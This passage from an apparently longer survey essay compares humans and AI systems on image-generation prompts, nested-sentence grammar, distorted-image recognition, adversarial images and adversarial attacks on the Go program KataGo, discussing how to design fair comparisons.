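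Marcus's watch is a good example of a failure that has persisted. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and when the prompt gave no time, 67% of the images had all three clocks at 10:10. The 20 current models got all three requested times right in only 34% of images. Describing the position of the hands in words did not help (30%), but adding a drawing of a dial with the right time raised the figure to 75%. The models can evidently draw hands at other angles, but they cannot reliably turn a written time into a picture without falling back on the 10:10 so common in advertisements.

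*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a set of 801 prompts chosen because current image generators fail them. The prompts include 23 dice that add up to 131 and a boat's compass with its needle pointing at the setting sun. An image scores only if it meets every hard requirement. The best dedicated image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100. OpenAI's image models have improved with each release, from 5.2 for GPT-4o's generator to 6.0, 10.2 and then 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, September 2026). Hu and colleagues did not give the prompts to human illustrators, so the size of the gap between these models and people is unknown.

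Having a language model reason through and rewrite the prompts first helped most. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, did this, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. A weaker rewriting model brought almost no gain. On prompts that need a calculation, such as the dice, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model worked out the numbers and the generator only had to draw them. On spatial and three-dimensional prompts, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. In 2025, after GPT-4o failed an even longer prompt about a fox, Alexander guessed that the remedy would be to plan a picture and check it against the prompt in stages. Rewriting the prompt covers only the planning. The size of the image network again made little difference. Open models from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters all scored close to zero, although scores that low are hardly enough to distinguish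 between models.

Language models do even better when they write a program that draws the scene instead of using an image generator. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra do this, it scored 40.5, though the pictures were somewhat less beautiful. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) reports that such drawings have become useful for everyday design work, partly because the user or the model can edit the code. In his example the software did not show the model its own drawing, so he had to send it screenshots of the mistakes.

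Marcus could reasonably see this as support for his position, since a drawing program is an explicit description in symbols, with separate entries for each object, its colour and its place. But a neural network writes the program, and nobody had to build the symbols into the network. The result also counts against the claim that attention cannot handle discrete logic, since GPT models rely on attention too. On the prompts about quantity and precision, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 13.2.

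Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 has a year left and is on course so far. It is still easy to make an image generator fail, for example by asking for a clock showing 2:35. His explanation looks weaker, because he blamed limitations inherent in language models, yet a language model could already draw that clock more or less perfectly in code in 2025.

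## Nested sentences: a gap produced by the test

When Surge AI gave Marcus's prompts to people, many of them gave the same strange answers as the models. A published gap in grammar research also disappeared after a closer look at how people and models had been tested. The gap concerned sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red." The outer clause is "the keys are red", and the inner one is "that the man near the cabinets holds". To choose "holds" over "hold", a reader has to connect the verb to "man" and ignore the plural nouns "keys" and "cabinets", even though "cabinets" is right next to the verb.

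Many linguists regard *recursion*, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind repeatedly, as central to human language. A system that had learned only which words tend to occur close together would probably write "cabinets hold".

### The original comparison

Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right or wrong verb form. The models got no instructions or examples, which researchers call *zero-shot* testing. They made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence left out "near the cabinets". When those words were included, the man was singular and the other nouns were plural, all four models, including the largest, fell below chance, preferring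 the incorrect "hold" more than half the time. Lakretz and colleagues attributed this to a shortcoming in how transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, handle recursion.

The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, which Lakretz and other colleagues described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students read sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. One faulty sentence translates as "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". The experimenters told the students what kinds of mistakes to expect and gave them 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After every answer, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). Each student judged 540 sentences.

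Even with this help, the students did only slightly better than chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences. The p-value was 0.028, which means pure guessing would do at least that well in about 3% of such experiments. The true margin may be even smaller. The score counted how many number mistakes the students caught, and about two-thirds of all the sentences appear to have contained some kind of mistake. A student who picked up on this and answered "incorrect" two-thirds of the time would have caught two-thirds of the mistakes without understanding the sentences.

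### The retest

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. He repeated the test with the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, putting either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Lappin writes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) that the prompt with two examples held less information than the students' instructions. With that prompt, the smaller model still matched people on every structure and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat them on almost every structure, and both models improved significantly with eight examples.

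Lampinen also reexamined the human data. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the students seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the practice block. So the original study had compared people who had practiced the task to models that had not.

The retest changed the model size as well as the prompt, since even the smaller Chinchilla had over four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. But Millière notes that GPT-3, which was 25 times larger than the smaller Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on these sentences without examples, so size alone did not close the gap. The examples probably explain most of the improvement, although a model may need to reach a certain size before it can use them.

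### Deeper nesting and stranger sentences

A model can sometimes get a nested sentence right without working out its structure, because if the sentence mentions a dog, a cat and chasing, the dog probably did the chasing. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, therefore paired ordinary sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, at one to six levels of nesting. One implausible sentence reads "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied." They then asked questions about who did what.

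The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the easiest questions correctly, first directly and then with written reasoning.

| Levels of nesting | Plausible, direct | Implausible, direct | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

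When Claude answered directly, it relied increasingly on plausibility as the nesting got deeper. Reasoning almost removed this weakness. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones.

This is a real weakness, but people may share it. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers, each on a single sentence so that nobody could practise. On plausible sentences with one to four levels of nesting, the volunteers answered 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% of all the questions correctly. Claude's averages without reasoning were 80%, 70%, 61% and 58%. Each human figure rests on only 18 answers, which is too few to say who did better but enough to show that people do not handle these sentences effortlessly.

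Some of the questions also look unfair to both humans and AI. After "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one hard question asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the expected answer is "none". Claude got only 44.5% of the hard questions right on plausible sentences with a single level of nesting, so nesting can hardly be the reason for the low score.

### How to make a test fair

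The psychologist Chaz Firestone described the general problem before either nested-sentence study of transformers. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), he borrowed his approach from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expect objects to fall, and may drop toys just because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone proposed three ways to remove such obstacles when comparing people with machines, and illustrated them mostly with image recognition.

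*A fair comparison limits machines as people are limited.* A change to a photo of a cat that is too small for a person to notice can make a network label it a dog. Researchers had taken this as a sign that networks process images very differently from people, but the human eye loses fine detail before the brain can use it. One team put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The resulting cat had visibly doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly tended to call it a dog too.

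*Limiting people as machines are limited.* Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same picture as grey and black bars, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people picked the network's label more often than chance.

A comparison between people and networks should fit the task to each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small crop that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the crop is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same crops, and the researchers concluded that only people rely on discrete features. However, they had chosen the crops by testing people. When another team chose crops by testing a network, the network's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.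 Lampinen's prompt follows the same principle. It gives a few examples, which suit a model that has learned to continue text, whereas written instructions would suit a student.

Fair testing can also confirm a difference. Firestone cites a study in which nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. None of his three remedies would help here. Giving the networks human limits could only make them worse, both sides had the same two possible answers, and the task did not seem designed around people, since even ducklings and insects can do similar ones. He compares the networks to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who was taught sign language to get around the limits of his vocal tract. Nim still never learned its grammar. But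 the conclusion covers only networks of that design, and Firestone notes that other researchers had found an inefficient, brute-force way to do the task.

### Inflated humans and human yardsticks

One source of unfair tests is what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he finds it in four common complaints about deep learning: that networks need too much data, that altered images fool them, that nobody can see how they reach a decision, and that they exploit loopholes in their rewards. He replies, for example, that human decisions are also opaque and that people are notorious for gaming rewards.

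Buckner left language out of his argument, but it applies well to the nested sentences. The imagined human reader can follow any grammatical sentence, whereas the students in Italy barely beat chance. To their credit, Lakretz and his colleagues had measured people and reported how narrow the margin was, though the words "Unlike Humans" in the later paper's title don't convey it.

Careless measurement can also make people look worse than they are. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) mentions a claim, based on a single human annotator, that an image classifier had outperformed humans.

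*Anthropocentric bias* is a broader idea. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use it for judging models by human standards without a good reason for applying those standards. They describe two forms:

- *Auxiliary oversight* means treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing, when something else in the test may have caused it. For example, a model may give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet do worse when asked which sentence is better English. The question adds a task of its own.
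- *Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a success because the model achieved it in a non-human way. If a network has learned a general method for adding numbers, it can add, even if people use a different method.

Anthropofabulation means exaggerating how well people perform a task, while mechanistic chauvinism means insisting that a system perform it the way people do. The distinction matters because Chinchilla probably did not handle nested sentences the way a person does. Lappin attributes such results to the models' perfect access to every earlier word, whereas people have limited memory. This difference is a good reason not to use the model's success as evidence about how the human mind works, but it is no reason to deny that the model can do the task.

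### Did the prompt reveal the ability or teach it?

Lampinen's examples may have taught Chinchilla something it could not do before. More generally, a defender of a model can always say that it has the competence and that the test conditions hid it, perhaps because the harness was poor or the model ran out of room for its answer. If every failure counts as a performance problem, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

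*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) goes further by questioning whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all. People find nested sentences hard partly because their time and working memory are limited. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a model handles them. Claude's results suggest otherwise, since its accuracy on the most deeply nested implausible sentences more than doubled when it could write out its reasoning first.

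The defence is irrefutable when its excuse is vague, but a specific excuse can be tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles in which a model has to continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders blamed poor counting. If the defenders are right, a model that can run a program to do the counting should do well with the scrambled alphabet too. If it still fails, the defenders lose that excuse, and each new one they need strengthens the case that the ability is missing. Firestone reached his verdict on the nine networks this way, though he conceded that another test might still prove him wrong.

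For the nested sentences, the content of the examples matters most for telling whether the prompt taught the model to handle nesting or revealed that it already could. If examples of simple sentences helped as much as nested ones, the model could not have learned to handle nesting from the prompt. Another test would be to give the same prompt to a network that had never learned English grammar. If that network improved just as much, it would be learning from the prompt. Lampinen's results suggest that the prompt mostly revealed an existing ability, since two examples are very little to learn a grammatical rule from and the models also handled deeper nesting than the human experiment had included. But the further gain from eight examples is compatible with some learning.

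The same doubt applies to the students, who also seem to have needed several attempts before they beat chance. If practice taught them the skill, they did not have it at the start either. As long as practice counts the same way for both groups, the comparison does not support the claim that people had an ability the models lacked.

Researchers could get more direct evidence by looking inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For the sentence about the keys, they could check whether a model given no examples still represents "man" as singular when it reaches the verb. But a powerful probe might learn the task itself, and the model might hold the information without using it. So they would also have to alter the information and see whether the model's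 choice of verb changed. If it did, the model already had part of what it needed before it saw any examples.

The Italian study did something similar with an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Switching off an average of two of its 1,300 units reduced it to chance performance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. This small mechanism could track only one distant subject at a time, so while it held the outer subject, it could not reliably hold the inner one. The network's failure therefore had an internal cause and was not just a product of the test. Lakretz and colleagues had no such explanation for transformers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that this kind of evidence is still scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's parameters, which mostly restricts researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

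## Recognising distorted images

Most of Firestone's examples involved image classifiers, networks that label pictures. Researchers have compared these networks with people in the laboratory for about a decade, so we can follow one performance gap through several generations of machines.

Around 2018, the usual image classifier was a *convolutional network*, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. Developers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The best networks classified new photographs of the same sort at least as accurately as people did. But when experimenters added noise, blurred the pictures or lowered the contrast, the networks' accuracy fell steeply, while people's declined gradually.

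The networks also relied on different features than people did. Experimenters combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin, and asked what the picture showed. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults, 0.88 for children aged four to six, and typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks.

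A network in training picks up any feature that separates the labels. If fur is enough to tell cats from cars, the network doesn't have to learn a cat's outline. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. Blur wipes out fine texture but leaves large shapes visible, so a reliance on texture could explain part of the collapse too. In that case, more varied training pictures might have fixed the problem, which would fit the view that the networks lacked scale. But many cognitive scientists and neuroscientists proposed changing the networks' design instead.

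### Fifty-two networks and ninety people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison of the two remedies in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of distorted images. Twelve sets used distortions of adjustable strength, such as noise, low contrast and rotation. The other five consisted of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs altered to look like paintings, and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

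Each person sat in a dark room, saw an image for 200 milliseconds, and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or aeroplane. A flash of patterned noise followed every image. The short exposure and the noise were meant to limit signals sent back from later stages of vision in the brain to earlier ones, because the networks could only pass signals forward. This follows Firestone's advice to limit people as machines are limited, but people might have scored higher with more time.

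The 52 networks differed in design, training method and number of training images, which ranged from one million to about one billion.

| Kind of network | Number tested | Training images | Result on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 24 | About 1 million | Less accurate than people |
| Self-supervised (learns from images without labels) | 8 | About 1 million | About the same as the standard networks |
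| Adversarially trained (practises on images altered to fool it) | 5 | About 1 million | More shape bias, but worse on random distortions |
| Vision transformer (the design behind language models, applied to images) | 5 | 1 or 14 million | Better than standard networks at 1 million; the best one, at 14 million, beat people |
| Convolutional, with much more data | 9 | 14 to 940 million | Far better than standard networks; one beat people by a large margin |
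| CLIP (matches images with captions) | 1 | 400 million | Close to people |

More data helped more than anything else. Convolutional networks trained on enough images even outperformed a small vision transformer trained on one million images. Geirhos and colleagues had mixed feelings about this, as they found it intellectually disappointing that simply adding data helped so much when researchers had so many ideas for better designs.

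But the training data differed in more than quantity. Some of the largest training sets used another network's guesses as labels, and CLIP learned from captions. Larger collections may also have included more blurred, grey or noisy pictures, in which case the test was no longer out-of-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably not seen many of the exact distortions, but had probably seen more grey and low-contrast pictures than the other networks.

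### Right as often, but wrong on different pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on entirely different images. Geirhos and colleagues had shown the same images to several people, so they could check whether networks failed where people did. Simply counting how often a network and a person are both right or both wrong is misleading, because two accurate observers agree most of the time whatever they have in common. *Error consistency*, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

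error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of the images. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the images and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so they agree by chance on 0.905. If they agree on 93% of the images, their error consistency is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. In a set of 1,000 images, each would make 50 errors, and they would share 15 of them, compared with two or three by chance. A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a score of 0 means that they share no more errors than chance would produce.

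The gap in error consistency had closed much less. On 12 of the 17 sets, the more accurate networks made errors no more like people's than the less accurate ones did. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflicting cues and blurred images), error consistency rose almost in step with accuracy, and networks trained on a lot of data came closest to people. These were also the sets on which people had been more robust than most networks.

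Networks agreed with one another much more than with people, even when their designs differed. On edge drawings, two convolutional networks with different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Geirhos and colleagues found a consistency of only 0.10 between one of these networks and another of the same design trained on repainted photographs. The figures for silhouettes were 0.71 and 0.67, so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of image. Still, the edge-drawing result suggests that many of these errors come from shortcuts in the training pictures rather than from the design.

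CLIP's errors were the most human-like overall, and Geirhos and colleagues found that this advantage depended on combining captions with a vision transformer. A convolutional network trained in CLIP's way did very badly on the distorted images, so learning from captions was not enough. More data was not enough either, since a network trained on 300 million images was very accurate but had poor error consistency. To test whether better labels explained the advantage, they had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a standard network on the new labels, but it was no more robust.

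### Distortions that are not on the web

By 2025, the older tests had a contamination problem because developers were training classifiers on huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which contain plenty of noise, blur and compression damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One replaces each tile of the original image with a small picture of similar colour. Others cover the image with stickers or overlapping geometric shapes, or reduce it to bent vertical lines.

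The study tested 58 networks and 19 people. The people gave 11,400 answers and had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. On three of the distortions, the best network and the best person did about equally well, though people beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three (stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares), the best network did much better. Practice on familiar distortions can't explain this, so some of the improvement since 2018 is genuine robustness.

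That result compares the best network with the best person, which favours the networks because there were 58 of them and only 19 people. People still outperformed most of the networks on two of the distortions. After Li and colleagues trained one large vision transformer on the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The images therefore contained much more usable information than the network had been using before this training.

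Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had in 2021. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks had become better than people without becoming more like them. They suspect that the best networks combine many cues, probably including the background, so that no single distortion makes them fail. This is good news for someone who wants a classifier that works in fog, and rejecting such a classifier because people see differently would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. The difference matters more to scientists who want to use networks as models of human vision, and to anyone who has to predict when a machine will fail.

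### What kind of errors?

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at the errors in the data that Geirhos and colleagues published. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, pointed out that averages over all distortions mix easy images with ones people can't recognise. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than chance, and comparing errors there is pointless because even two people don't make similar errors. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the conditions by how much they lowered human accuracy and left out the group in which people were guessing.

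Networks trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, came closest to people on both moderately and severely distorted images. Among the other networks, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did when the distortion was moderate, but less like people's when it was severe. No network agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other.

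*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares which categories people and networks mistake for which. An observer may often call a cat a dog but seldom call a dog a cat. People had imbalances like this in 71% of possible category pairs, but the imbalances were slight. Networks had them in only 54% of pairs, but their average imbalance was more than three times as large, because they tended to give the same few answers when a picture was hard to recognise.

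Training networks on distorted images reduced the size of these imbalances to the human level or below, but the imbalances appeared in fewer pairs than in people. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Caglar and colleagues counted every imbalance, however small. These networks made fewer errors than people, so they had fewer chances to show an imbalance.

### Behaviour and brain recordings

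None of these comparisons isolates scale, because the researchers mostly tested networks that other people had trained in different ways. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves and varied the design, the size and the number of training images separately. They then checked whether each network confused the same objects as primates did on 240 test images, and how well its internal activity could predict recordings from four visual areas of the macaque brain.

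In the curves fitted to the results, C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. A score of 1 is the highest possible given the noise in the measurements.

- Similarity in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06
- Similarity to brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

The behavioural curve keeps rising towards a perfect score, but very slowly. Ten times the computing power removes about 13% of the remaining shortfall, and halving the shortfall takes about 100,000 times as much. The brain curve climbs faster at first and then levels off at 0.48. Extra data helped more than extra parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that, as computing power C increases, the number of training images should grow roughly as C^0.7 and network size as C^0.3. Different designs reached about the same level once they had enough data.

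The rising curve does not necessarily contradict the stagnant error consistency in the LAION-C experiment, because the two studies measured different things. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, similarity in behaviour closely followed the networks' accuracy, and the networks had not yet overtaken people on badly distorted images. Their forecast of a perfect score also extends the curve far beyond the networks they trained, and they warn that it may not hold there.

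A follow-up paper, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), found the same levelling off in eight datasets of brain recordings, which included brain scans and electrical and magnetic recordings from people. It also found that much of the shortfall depended on how the researchers made the comparison, so the levelling off is weaker evidence that the approach is wrong in kind than it looks. To predict a recording from a network's activity, researchers first have to fit a translation between the two, using images for which they have both. Adding more of these images improved the scores more than any change to the networks did. For four of the eight datasets, the fitted curves rose to 1.

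Gokce and colleagues also trained networks directly on brain recordings. This usually helped, and they concluded that the ceiling reflected the limits of ordinary training on images, not just those of the design. But the gain was tiny. In a small vision transformer, average similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while object recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The translation experiment is stronger evidence. It suggests that a shortage of recordings has made the networks look less like brains than they are, but it can't show how much of the ceiling would remain, because the curves that reach 1 are also extrapolations.

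### Blurring the picture

For a while, the classifier with the most human-like errors was one that researchers at Google had made from the image generator Imagen. It reached an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 0.99. The researchers suggested that learning to generate images might make a network see more like a person, which would favour a change of approach. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point to a simpler possible explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, removing fine detail.

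They tested an ordinary classifier, an open version of CLIP, on images they had either shrunk in the same way or blurred. They did not retrain the classifier.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Imagen as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
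| Open CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Open CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| Open CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap in error consistency between this classifier and people, and all of the gap in shape bias. The very large vision transformer had a high shape bias, so scale can evidently help with shape bias, but its errors were no more similar to people's than those of the unblurred CLIP.

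Part of the improvement may come from the classifier's lower accuracy, because a network that is nearly always right can't share many of people's errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on these tests is 0.674, for a network with 67% accuracy. But lower accuracy alone would not have helped. Making the classifier give wrong answers at random until it matched people's 72% accuracy would have reduced its error consistency.

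Wolff and colleagues attribute this to human vision, which loses fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, so people never saw the sharp images. Measurements of human vision published in 1979 imply a blur of almost exactly the strength that worked best for the classifier. When the researchers used the human sensitivity curve as the filter, they got an error consistency of 0.365, so the result does not depend on choosing the blur to suit the test.

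This favours the unfair-test reading for a large part of the gap in errors. The 200-millisecond limit was meant to make the comparison fair by limiting human visual processing, but it also deprived people of detail that was still available to the networks. However, the explanation has been tested only at this exposure. With more time, people make few errors on these images, and many of those are lapses of attention, which leaves little to compare.

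The gap in shape bias is different, because blurring shows that the network already had the competence to recognise shapes. But it still relied more on texture when texture was available, as it usually is in camera images, which are usually sharp.

### Training in the order of a child's development

Lu and colleagues changed that preference. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues combined decades of measurements into a schedule from birth to age 25 and applied it to the training images, so a network began with very poor pictures and gradually received better ones. The test images were always sharp.

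They used a standard convolutional network and 1.5 million images, a tiny fraction of the number used to train CLIP. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and recognised 63.0% of objects. One version of the schedule raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy slightly, to 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and the strongest reached 0.90, within the human range. The amount of data was also the same in every version, so this is a different question from whether a machine could learn language from as little as a child hears.

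Contrast mattered most in this experiment, although earlier attempts had concentrated on blur. A network that received only the blur part of the schedule had a shape bias of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for one that received only the contrast part. At low contrast sensitivity, the weakest patterns in a picture disappear, and Lu and colleagues argue that these are mostly texture, while the strong ones carry the overall shape. Shape bias was also clearly lower when they shuffled the stages, so that the network saw the same mixture of poor and good images in random order.

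A network can show a high shape bias on pictures with conflicting cues without using shape in general. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether networks could find abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, which people do easily. A network trained on repainted photographs, an older way of raising shape bias, found 14% of them. The network with the strongest developmental schedule found 36%, compared with 9% after ordinary training, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a large improvement for a small network, but it still missed most of the shapes.

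Texture bias looks like a missing part under the rule that a system lacked a part if the trained network stays at the centre after the repair. The missing part belongs to the training, since the network's design and the collection of photographs stay the same. Scale was not useless, since the vision transformer with 22 billion parameters had reached 0.87 by another route, but the result shows that there was a route that needed far fewer resources.

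It is less clear whether such training also makes networks' errors more like people's. Wolff and colleagues report that networks trained on blurred images in an earlier study had an error consistency well below 0.2. Blurring the test images led to much higher error consistency. This may be because training changes which cues a network relies on, while blurring the test images removes information that people did not have.

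### Images made to mislead

Unlike an image damaged by noise or blur, an *adversarial image* is made by deliberately searching for a change that makes a network give a wrong answer. One example is the cat in Firestone's discussion that a network labels a dog. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers run such searches during training and teach the network to answer correctly, but this has side effects. In the 2021 comparison, the more adversarial training a network had received, the worse it coped with random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50%.

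Developmental training also made networks harder to fool. Under one strong attack, Lu and colleagues measured 39% accuracy after developmental training and 11% after ordinary training. Their method took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. But even networks built to resist attacks remain vulnerable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four of the best. The most robust recognised 79.7% of ordinary photographs but only 62.3% under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

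Reznik and colleagues tested whether these networks draw the line between categories where people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car. Then they asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority's choice predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. The four networks matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

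The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because whenever two networks disagree about two labels, a person's answer must match exactly one of them. One network could still have stood out, but none did. If one network's boundaries between labels had matched people's, it would have scored about 86% and the others less.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither a network's size nor its robustness was clearly related to how well it agreed with people. A test of only 17 networks could have missed a modest relation, but there is no sign here that larger or more robust networks would close the gap. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training teaches a network to be stable only close to real photographs, not on stranger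 pictures. That again suggests something is missing from the training, and they propose trying networks that learn what each category looks like instead of only how to tell categories apart.

The comparison is still lopsided in one respect, because the search could query each network thousands of times to find its weak points. Attackers have done the same with game-playing programs, but nobody can do it to a single person's visual system, so people may have weak points that no experiment has found.

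## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Attacks on game-playing programs had a striking success in Go, a board game in which computers have beaten the best human players since 2016.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group usually means losing the game.

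KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A *tree search* then follows the likely moves several steps ahead, applying the rules exactly, and adjusts the network's estimate. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. In September 2026 it played an official match against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, so Shin got a two-stone head start and extra time. He won two games to one.

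### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random parameters and played against a copy of KataGo whose parameters were fixed. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random beginner would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers first matched the attacker against an early version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved on to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

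The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. The trick is close to a technicality, although KataGo had trained under those rules. Wang's group blocked it with a hand-written restriction on passing, then trained another attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

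The new attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

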